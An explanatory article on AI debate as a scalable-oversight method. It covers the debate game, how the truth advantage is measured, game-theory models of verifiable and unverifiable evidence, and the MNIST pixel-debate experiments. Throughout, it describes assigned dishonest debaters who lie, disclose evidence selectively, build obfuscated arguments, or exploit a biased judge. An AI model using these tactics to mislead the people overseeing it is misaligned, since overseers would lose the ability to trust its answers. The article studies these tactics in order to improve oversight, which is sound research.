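# Checkable evidence and information gaps as sources of truth's advantage in AI debate

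## How AI debate works and what it means for truth to have an advantage

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is now among the best-known proposals in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

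The proposal responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works where people can recognise a good output. In an example from Irving and colleagues, anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, even though few people could steer it through one. But when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A second AI system could look for flaws, but its objections may be mistaken too, and the rater may be no better at judging them than at judging the original answer. Debate lets the two systems keep answering each other until they reach a point that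 the judge can settle.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

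Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument instead of working through beaches, prices and weather. The reasoning is that a strong debater would have taken a better line if one were available, so the outcome of one line is evidence about the lines not taken. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go can get a fair idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game between them and checking the score.

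Debate is mainly a way to train models. Copies of a model debate each other many times and learn from the verdicts. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. They present the claim as an empirical one, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. Much depends on the judge, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on how to test debate with people, describes two possibilities. A judge who can check facts but does not know where to look may do very well when an honest debater points to the relevant ones, but a judge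 with a strong bias may reward whichever debater appeals to that bias, in which case debate would make it worse.

In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other the incorrect one, and call them honest and dishonest whatever either of them believes. According to Irving and colleagues, the purpose is to learn whether the honest side beats any liar. If it does, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learned to play the game well would become honest. Beating any liar is a demanding standard. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with unpractised debaters might find that honesty wins even though practised ones would learn to lie successfully.

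### Knowing more and thinking better

Debate is meant for systems that reason better than their judges. In 2018 such systems were rare, because AI models were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on.

That substitution separates two kinds of experiment. With an information gap, the debaters have seen facts or a text that the judge has not. With an ability gap, everyone sees the same problem, but the debaters are better at solving it. Researchers now create ability gaps by pairing strong models with weaker judges, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots). In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight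 Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) created one by giving the debaters, but not the judge, a calculator.

Ability gaps probably resemble the eventual problem more closely, while information gaps are easier to get working and may plausibly show similar dynamics, according to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note. The similarity may be limited, because a debate over a hidden text can help the judge just by bringing the relevant passage into view. When the judge can already see the whole problem, debate can help only by making the judge better at checking. Success at retrieving evidence therefore need not carry over to verifying an answer, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats the two as separate achievements.

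### The QuALITY questions

Several of the best-known information-gap experiments use the same set of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, about English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Freelance writers, many with backgrounds in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it.

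Two groups of readers then tested every question. The first group read the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of these readers found it answerable and unambiguous and there was a majority label for the correct answer. Five other readers saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of these timed readers got the question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. The writers earned bonuses for such questions. On a sample of the hard subset, the majority answer of three new readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

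"Hard" here means hard to look up in a hurry. The reasoning may still be simple, and the answer need not be scattered across the whole story. Untimed readers judged that about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text as context. For debate experiments, researchers usually keep only two of the four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context could answer, since a single quotation from either debater might have ended those debates. They used only the science fiction, because general knowledge cannot tell a judge what happened in an obscure invented story.

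### What to compare a debate with

If a judge picks the right answer after 80% of debates, the debates may have helped a lot or not at all. To find out, experimenters need to know how often the same judge, or a similar one, picks the right answer under other conditions.

The simplest comparison is with an unaided judge, who sees only the question and the two answers. Authors call this the naive judge, the blind judge or direct question answering. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, build this comparison into the debate session by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Another comparison is with a judge who has full access to the source text, reads it and answers directly. This gives a rough ceiling for what a debate about the text could achieve.

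Consultancy lies between the two. A single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most studies, the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which a rater cannot check the claims of an expert who may or may not be honest. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would read as much per round as in a debate.

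Kenton and colleagues consider this form of consultancy a weak baseline for debate because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues put the objection more sharply, saying a win over consultancy shows that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. One remedy is open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Elasky and colleagues use a version of this, so the only handicap in their consultancy is the lack of a critic. The unaided judge is also a weak baseline when the source text is hidden, because that judge has less information than the judge of a debate, and almost any honest excerpt would help.

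### Truth advantage and judge accuracy

The truth advantage is how much more often a debater of a given skill wins when arguing for the correct answer than when arguing for the incorrect one. It is easily confused with judge accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Debate is useful in practice to the extent that it raises judge accuracy above a baseline.

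*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures the truth advantage with Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. Each model gets one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. If the first rating is *d* points higher than the second, the Elo formula gives the honest side a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning when the model debates a copy of itself. That chance is 50% when *d* is zero and about 64% when *d* is 100.

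When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the truth advantage can be calculated from judge accuracy, and vice versa. If the judge is right in 75% of such debates, the model wins 75% of the time with the correct answer and 25% with the incorrect one, an advantage of 50 percentage points. This doesn't work for consultancy, where the judge hears a different conversation depending on which answer the consultant defends. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore score each case separately and take the difference, log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the consultant's answer after hearing the case for it. If *p* is 0.8 for a truthful consultant and 0.6 for a lying one, the score is about 0.29, which favors the truth even though the judge still considers the lying consultant's answer more likely right than wrong.

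A debate can give truth a large advantage, or beat consultancy, and still not be worth holding. The following invented numbers show correct verdicts out of 100 two-answer questions, first where the judge sees the whole problem and then where the judge cannot see the source text.

| Condition | Judge sees the whole problem | Source text hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 80 | 50 |
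| Consultancy (correct answer half the time) | 60 | 60 |
| Debate | 75 | 75 |
| Judge with full access | 80 (same as unaided) | 95 |

The consultancy figure comes from a consultant who convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 60% of the time when arguing for the incorrect one. If the consultant argues for each on 50 of 100 questions, the judge is right on 40 of the first 50 and 20 of the other 50, or 60% overall. In both columns, debate is 15 points more accurate than consultancy and has a truth advantage of 50 points. In the right-hand column, debate also raises the judge's accuracy 25 points above guessing. In the left-hand column, the judge would have been more accurate without the debate, because the dishonest debater talked the judge out of more right answers than the honest debater supplied. Much of the honest debater's success in that column reflects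 what the judge already knew.

Judge accuracy can also be high when truth has no advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a rule under which a model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the model happens to be truthful, the judge will be highly accurate, even though a lie would have succeeded just as well.

### Where the advantage could come from

One possible source of truth's advantage is evidence that nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin flip is useless if the coin is never revealed. In their experiment, debaters revealed true pixels of a hidden image, and in later experiments, software confirmed that quotations came from the source text. Such guarantees rule out invented evidence, but a debater can still disclose selectively, showing only the true facts that favour its side. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026)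 adds that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it.

Truth's advantage may also come from the debaters' superior knowledge or skill. An honest debater who knows the material can spot a false claim that the judge would have missed, though the same knowledge helps a dishonest debater build a better lie. Easier questions might also account for some of truth's success, either because the judge finds the wrong answer implausible from the start or because a few facts are enough to establish the right one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) centers its mathematical model on the length of the debate relative to the number of facts the answer depends on.

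The remaining possible source of truth's advantage is the structure of the argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the hope that each debater can focus on a flaw in the other's case, then on a flaw in the reply, until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate.

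A debate about a QuALITY story can combine all of these. The debaters have read the story but the judge has not, software verifies the quotations, one passage may decide the question, and the debaters may end up disagreeing only about what that passage means. An honest debater's win doesn't by itself show which factor mattered. Finding out requires experiments that change one factor at a time, for instance by letting the judge read the story or by no longer verifying quotations. Without any outside checks, the judge can only test the arguments for consistency and compare them with what the judge already believes.

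## What a judge can learn from rivals with and without proof

A short proof confirms Irving and colleagues' remark about the hidden coin and shows the conditions under which a debate can't be useful.

### The hidden coin

Suppose a fair coin has landed, and both debaters have seen it but the judge has not. One debater argues for heads and the other for tails, and either may say anything. Whatever method the judge uses, it gives each possible transcript a probability that the judge answers "heads". The debater arguing for heads tries to raise that probability, and the other tries to lower it.

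If the debate has a fixed number of turns and a finite stock of possible statements, it is a finite zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem applies. By that theorem the game has a value, *v*. The heads debater has a strategy that makes the judge answer "heads" with probability at least *v*, whatever the other debater does, and the tails debater has a strategy that keeps the probability at or below *v*. The debaters have the same statements to choose from whichever way the coin landed, and the judge applies the same rule, so *v* is the same in both cases. If both debaters play optimally, the judge is right with probability *v* when the coin shows heads and 1 − *v* when it shows tails. Each happens half the time, so

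judge accuracy = *v*/2 + (1 − *v*)/2 = 1/2.

The truth advantage is zero as well, because the heads debater wins with probability *v* whether honest or not. Knowing how the coin landed makes no difference, because a liar could make any statement that an honest debater could. Extra rounds or cross-examination may change *v*, but they can't make it depend on the coin. A biased coin doesn't help either. If heads has probability *p*, accuracy is *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*), which never exceeds the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, the accuracy the judge would get by ignoring the debate and naming the likelier side.

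### Occasional checks

Now suppose that the judge looks at the coin with probability *q* and otherwise guesses. Accuracy becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

If the judge checks with probability *q*, the honest side wins with probability (1 + *q*)/2 and the dishonest side with (1 − *q*)/2, so the truth advantage is *q*. A judge who checks 20% of the time is right in 60% of debates, and one who checks 80% of the time is right in 90%.

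The formula assumes a perfect check and a judge who can only guess without it. If the check gives the right answer only with probability *r*, accuracy is 1/2 + *q*(*r* − 1/2). Checking 80% of the time with a check that is right 75% of the time therefore gives 70% accuracy instead of 90%. If the check is perfect but the judge would be right with probability *b* without it, accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. For a judge who already gets 80% right, checking one debate in five adds only 4 points.

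Rare checks may still be useful in training, where they affect which answers the debaters choose to defend. Suppose the debaters pick their own answers and the judge chooses a winner at random when they agree. Against an honest opponent, a liar wins only if the judge doesn't check and guesses wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)/2. A truthful debater would agree with that opponent and win half the time, so honesty is the better strategy for any *q* above zero.

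This changes if the judge is biased. If the judge picks the false answer with probability *f* when there is no check, a liar wins with probability (1 − *q*)*f*, and lying is the better strategy whenever that is more than 1/2. At *q* = 0.2, this happens once the judge picks the false answer in more than 62.5% of unchecked cases. At *q* = 0.5 or above, lying is never the better strategy, however biased the judge is.

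### Talk that nobody can verify

Economists call statements cheap talk when they can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value, and that communication can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

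Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, assumes that the true value and the action both lie between 0 and 1, that higher values make both parties want higher actions, and that the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. The result requires senders whose value falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals to be indifferent between the two resulting actions. Otherwise, some senders near the boundary would switch messages.

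For example, suppose that all values are equally likely, that each party loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal, and that the sender's ideal is always 0.1 above the receiver's. The most informative equilibrium has two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who observes 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. If the sender's ideal were 0.25 or more above the receiver's, the sender could convey nothing.

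A consultant who only wants the judge to accept one assigned answer is in a worse position than this sender. If some message made acceptance more likely, the consultant would send it whether or not the answer was true, so the judge should learn nothing from it. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative.

Adding a second adviser can help, even without proof, if the receiver has a way to punish both. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders". Both advisers report the truth, and if their reports conflict, the receiver takes an action that both dislike. Neither gains by lying about something the other will report truthfully. More generally, Ambrus and Takahashi showed that two advisers can reveal everything only if, for each pair of conflicting reports, the receiver has a reasonable response that leaves neither better off for having lied.

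A debate verdict cannot meet this condition. When one debater reports heads and the other tails, the judge can fully deter either debater from lying only by ruling for the other, and cannot rule for both. A judge who could make both debaters lose would avoid the problem, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

Rival advisers can also be informative when a decision has several dimensions. If one adviser wants more spending on roads but is neutral about parks, and the other wants more spending on parks but is neutral about roads, the receiver can ask each about the subject on which that adviser has no reason to lie. In theory, this can reveal everything the advisers know. Vespa and Wilson tested such settings in the laboratory for *Communication with Multiple Senders*. Receivers got all the information in some of them, but usually got only part of it. Advisers exaggerated, and receivers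 relied on rules of thumb that varied with the advisers they faced. A judge choosing between two answers can't use this method, because each debater has a stake in the only thing the judge has to decide.

### Why silence counts against a speaker who has proof

In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom made the opposite assumption. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that speakers in their models can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For instance, a seller might choose whether to show a buyer a genuine inspection report.

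Suppose the report grades a product from 1 to 4, every grade is equally likely, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect 2.5, so a seller with a 4 would show the report. Buyers would then expect only 2 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 3 would show it too. That would lower the expectation to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would also show it. Only a seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing the report, and buyers can work out that silence means a grade of 1. Economists call this unraveling.

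Unraveling happens only if buyers know that the seller has a report, disclosure costs nothing, and sellers always gain when buyers think better of the product. The requirements for the evidence are modest. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, points out that it is enough if each speaker can either prove the exact truth or show nothing.

With evidence of this kind, a judge may not need a debate. If a lone consultant could show the coin whenever it supported the assigned answer, the judge could always be right by accepting the answer when the consultant showed the coin and rejecting it otherwise. Missing proof is weaker evidence that the answer is false when the consultant might not have proof of a true answer. If a consultant with a true answer can prove it only with probability *k*, the same rule gives accuracy of (1 + *k*)/2 when half the assigned answers are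 true. This matches the formula for occasional checks, but every mistake is now a true answer that the judge rejects for lack of proof. A limit on how much a speaker can show also makes missing evidence less informative, because the speaker may have left out a helpful fact for lack of room.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's, the parties provide verifiable information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which variables matter and understands what each party wants, because such a person can draw the right conclusion from silence. Competition is not generally enough for a less capable decision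 maker, but it becomes more useful when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision maker then needs less knowledge and sophistication.

According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the truth is fully revealed if, in every possible state of the world, some sender wants that state known. In a debate, the honest debater always does. If every relevant fact favors one answer or the other, and the debaters can show as many facts as they like, each will show the facts that help their own side, and the judge will see them all. The judge doesn't have to ask why either debater left a fact out, because the other will have shown it.

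Often a speaker can prove only part of a claim. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied informed speakers who send messages in turn to a decision maker who knows very little about their preferences or strategies. The speakers care about the decision, not the information itself. A working paper by Lipman and Seppi, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials and political debates as examples. Lipman and Seppi found that surprisingly little proof is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences, because one of them will then have a reason to correct any mistaken inference.

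Suppose a debater claims that a long story never mentions the hero's sister. No single passage can prove this, but one that mentions her would refute it. The judge can provisionally accept the claim and reject it only if the rival produces such a passage. This works if the rival knows the story, can show the passage and wants the claim to fail.

Whether proof helps the judge depends on which debater holds it. Suppose that a photograph of the coin exists only when the coin shows tails. If the tails debater has the photograph whenever it exists, the judge can always be right by answering "heads" unless it is shown. If only the heads debater has it, that debater will never show it, and the judge can do no better than chance.

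### Judging by how much each side could have shown

Both sides of a question often have some genuine evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how a judge could tell which side has more without seeing it all. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have more often accompanied rising or falling productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32 and can check only four examples from each of two rival economists.

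Both economists can supply four examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone. The politician can still learn something by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as one for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

In the formal model, the truth determines which arguments each debater can make. The judge publicly commits to a rule that sets each debater's probability of winning for every possible pair of arguments. The debaters then simultaneously choose one argument each. The error is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

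If the debaters can't see each other's options, the judge can rank all the arguments either debater could make in one random order and declare the debater who plays the higher-ranked argument the winner. Each debater then plays their highest-ranked available argument. If the deserving debater has *w* options and the other has *l*, each option is equally likely to rank highest, so the judge picks the wrong winner with probability *l*/(*w* + *l*). With 10,000 options against 100, this probability is 1/101.

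In the wage example, asking each economist for a single case would give an error of 8/40, or 20%. Asking for four at once would cut the error to about 0.2%, because one economist could then choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70.

The judge can do better still if the debaters know each other's options. The judge marks a small random share of the arguments, prefers marked arguments to unmarked ones, and randomly picks a winner in advance for every pair of marked arguments. In the wage example, Heckett and Conitzer mark about 0.45% of the sets. On average, the economist with weaker support has 0.3 marked sets and the other has about 162. The better-supported economist knows what the opponent could play and can almost always find a marked set that beats the opponent's choice. The judge picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

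As the ratio *w*/*l* grows, this method's error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the ratio. No such guarantee is possible in general without knowledge of the opponent's options. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which every rule has an error of at least *l*/(2*w*). When both debaters have the same number of options in that game, the bound is 1/2, the same as for the hidden coin.

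The judge can do better than chance even when the debaters have equal numbers of arguments, because the truth can also affect which arguments are available. In another of their examples, modelled on rock-paper-scissors, each debater has one argument, the deserving debater's always beats the other's, and the judge never errs. If the deserving debater has all three arguments but cannot see the opponent's, the judge's lowest possible error rises to at least 1/6, because the debater can no longer infer the opponent's argument from their own and has to guess which of the three will win.

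These results show that selective disclosure can be informative, but the rules would be hard to use. In the wage example, the table of outcomes has about 65 million rows and as many columns. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. The rules also identify the side with more available arguments. That side is correct by definition in the wage example, but it may not be elsewhere.

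### Where real debates depart from the hidden coin

The proof that the judge stays at chance assumes that the truth affects neither which statements the debaters can make nor how the judge decides between them. In debates over a hidden story, verified quotations break the first assumption, because a debater cannot get a false quotation marked as genuine. When there is only an ability gap, the second assumption fails because the judge sees the problem and can test the arguments against it. For example, a judge who cannot factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that the number isn't prime. If it were prime, no debater could produce factors that passed this test.

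The proof also assumes that lying takes no extra effort and carries no penalty. Models that drop this assumption fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, and some real debates may belong there. A language model trained to be truthful, for example, may argue less fluently for an answer it would label false, which would give truth an advantage even without evidence. This advantage might not last, since training the model to win debates would reward it for arguing both sides equally well. Having to keep a story consistent also makes lying harder, but a sufficiently skilled liar could invent a consistent story.

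If a more skilled debater beats its rival with probability *s* on either side of an uncheckable question, and each argues the correct answer half the time, judge accuracy is still *s*/2 + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2. A skill gap creates a truth advantage only if it depends on which side is true, as when the same model argues better for correct answers. When evidence is available, a skill gap can make individual verdicts less reliable, because a weak honest debater may fail to find the evidence.

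Most judges know something relevant, unlike the judge of the hidden coin. This knowledge raises accuracy with or without a debate. It can also make the debate more useful by helping the judge recognize a bad argument.

The results on disclosure and partial proof also depend on an opponent who knows the truth. Suppose the honest debater points to the right evidence with probability *k*. The judge can then settle the question with probability *q*, and otherwise guesses between two answers. Accuracy is (1 + *kq*)/2. With *q* = 0.8, accuracy is 90% if the honest debater always points to the right evidence, but 70% if it does so only half the time. Debaters who have both read the same short story come close to meeting the assumption that the opponent knows the truth. In debates about open-world claims, neither debater may know the answer, and obfuscated arguments violate the assumption by definition.

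## Revealing single pixels: the first test with evidence that cannot be faked

The first experiment on AI debate gave the honest debater close to ideal conditions, because both debaters knew the answer and neither could fake the evidence. In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and let the debaters argue only by revealing single pixels.

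### The MNIST game

The judges were small neural networks that Irving and colleagues trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, meaning pixels that contain some of the handwriting. A judge trained on 6 pixels named 59.4% of test digits correctly, and one trained on 4 pixels named 48.2%. Guessing would give about 10%. The judges then stayed fixed, so they could not adapt to the debaters.

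Each debate had four steps:

1. Both debaters see the whole digit, and the judge sees none of it.
2. The honest debater claims the correct digit, and the dishonest debater claims a different one.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has 4 or 6.
4. The judge scores all ten digits on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

A program, rather than trained models, chose both debaters' moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that are working best. It ran 10,000 trials per move and used the judge to evaluate the result of each. These trials covered little of the game, since a digit with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 858 billion sequences of six pixels.

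The dishonest debater could claim any of nine wrong digits. To find the best lie, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each wrong digit and counted an image as an honest win only if no lie succeeded. They averaged three runs per lie because the search is partly random and a lie could win a single game by luck. Without the averaging, the honest debater won slightly less often, 87.7% of the time with 6 pixels and 83.8% with 4.

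They also tried the game without precommitment. In that version, the dishonest debater never names a digit, the judge picks the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the dishonest debater wins if that pick is wrong.

| Pixels | Judge accuracy, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
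| 4 | 48.2% | Dishonest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Dishonest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With precommitment, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% at 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% at 4. The dishonest debater won on 11.1% of images in the 6-pixel game, so the truth advantage was 77.8 points, even though the dishonest side had nine lies to choose from. The judge did far better in the debate than with random pixels, although half the debate's pixels came from a debater trying to mislead it. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie.

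### Why precommitment mattered

Precommitment helps because the honest debater can show different pixels against different lies. The judge also compares two digits instead of ten, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because the honest debater has to beat all nine lies. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, the true digit would win every game only if it had the highest of the ten scores, which is the test the judge already faces with random pixels.

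In one game that Irving and colleagues describe, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit either digit. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. If the liar had claimed the digit was a 7, which also has a stroke there, those pixels would be less useful, but the honest debater could show the bottom curve instead.

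Without precommitment, one set of pixels has to make the true digit outscore all nine others. Any set that does this also beats each lie separately, so under perfect play precommitment can never hurt the honest side. A liar who hasn't committed can leave several wrong digits open and wait to see which one the honest debater fails to rule out.

Precommitment helped more when pixels were scarce. At 4 pixels, debate without precommitment added 11.5 points to the judge's accuracy, and precommitment added another 25.5. At 6 pixels, the gains were 15.0 and 14.5. An honest debater with only two pixels to show will struggle to exclude all nine wrong digits, but may be able to exclude the one its opponent has committed to.

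Precommitment also reduced the benefit of moving second. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, so the order in which they appeared cannot affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues point out that if the first player has a winning strategy, the second can copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest move. The second player can also respond to that move, and Kovařík and Carey prove that this is an advantage in a more general model of debate. Without precommitment, the honest debater won 17.4 percentage points more often when moving second at 4 pixels, and 14.1 points more often at 6. With precommitment, the difference was about 3 points in both games. Some of the advantage of moving second may have come from the search program, whose calculation is easier when no reply can follow.

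### Lies that only blank space could refute

The judge's errors on random pixels showed no obvious pattern, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels.

A 4 with an open top looks much like a 9 with its top stroke missing. The honest debater could refute the claim that it is a 9 only by showing that the space at the top is blank, which the rules did not allow. Calling a 9 a 4 is easier to expose, because a single pixel from the top stroke is strong evidence against a 4. An 8 is also a good lie, because it has strokes in most of the places where other digits have them, so showing more handwriting rarely rules it out.

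All the evidence was genuine, but the rules let debaters prove only that a stroke was present, not that it was absent. Quotations have the same limit, since quoting a passage cannot prove that a story never mentions the hero's sister.

A more sophisticated judge could have made up for some of this. A debater with a real 9 would want to show its top stroke, so a debater who claims a 9 and never shows that stroke should arouse suspicion, just as a seller's silence about an inspection report does. This judge could not draw that inference because it received only the positions and values of the revealed pixels, not who had revealed them or why, and it had been trained only on pixels chosen at random.

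### Cat or dog: one pixel as a threat

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play the debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game, and these pixels are the only evidence guaranteed to be genuine.

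In their example, the honest debater says that the center of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. The liar, who is arguing for a dog, replies that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is one of the blades. The honest debater objects that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar now needs another explanation, and the argument continues until the two disagree about one pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

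One pixel gives the judge very little information about a photograph, but the threat of revealing it can make many other claims believable. If a debater falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the opponent can reveal the pixel and win. If the opponent doesn't challenge the claim, the judge can treat it as true. Debaters therefore have a reason to be truthful even about pixels that nobody reveals. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit is not a serious constraint, and that the constraints that matter are how long the debate can run and whether the judge can follow it. Kovařík and Carey use similar reasoning to justify leaving lies out of their model.

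The threat of revealing a pixel works better than random checks by the judge, because the opponent can see which claims are false and check one of them. But the opponent must notice the lie and still have a pixel left to reveal, and the judge must treat one exposed lie as decisive. The threat also works only against claims that a pixel can contradict, and a pixel can't contradict "that is an eye" until the debaters have tied it to particular colors in particular places.

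The evidence that honesty wins this game is informal. Players at OpenAI found that the honest side usually won, though they often limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that the honest side may have won because people are bad at lying quickly. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People think of true details faster than they invent false ones, though an AI debater might not have that weakness.

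### How much the opponent contributed

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, not with consultancy, so the improvement might have come from well-chosen evidence rather than from having an opponent. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds a consultancy condition. It divides each image into 36 cells, including blank ones, and reveals four. The consultant picks whichever digit and cells will most convince the judge. In debate, the first debater picks a digit to defend, and an opponent chooses half the revealed cells.

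With a fixed judge trained on random cells, judge accuracy on MNIST was 60.6% for random cells, 90.4% for consultancy and 89.9% for a debate with four alternating moves. Adding an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy, but it did improve the first debater's choice of digit, which was correct 95.3% of the time, against 90.4% for the consultant. The improvement in the debater's choice is arguably the more important result, since debate is mainly a training method.

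The opponent mattered more on harder images. On pictures of clothing, altered so that simple statistics could not identify the item, the consultant's choice was right 50.6% of the time and the debater's 73.6%. The consultant found unusual combinations of cells that fooled the judge, and the opponent could block them. But averaging the judge's answers over every possible set of four cells, with no adviser, scored 72.5%. Across six sets of images, debate between the strongest players scored from 4.0 points below this averaging method to 1.8 points above it. According to the rerun, the opponent mostly kept the other side from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Averaging may work unusually well for images, though, because random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it.

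Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judges were trained on the games. On MNIST, judges who also knew which digit the first debater was defending reached 94.4% with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. Irving and colleagues had chosen not to train the judge alongside the debaters because that assumes access to the true answers, which debate is supposed to work without. The argument for training is that a fixed judge treats chosen evidence as if it were random, which a person who understood the game would be less likely to do.

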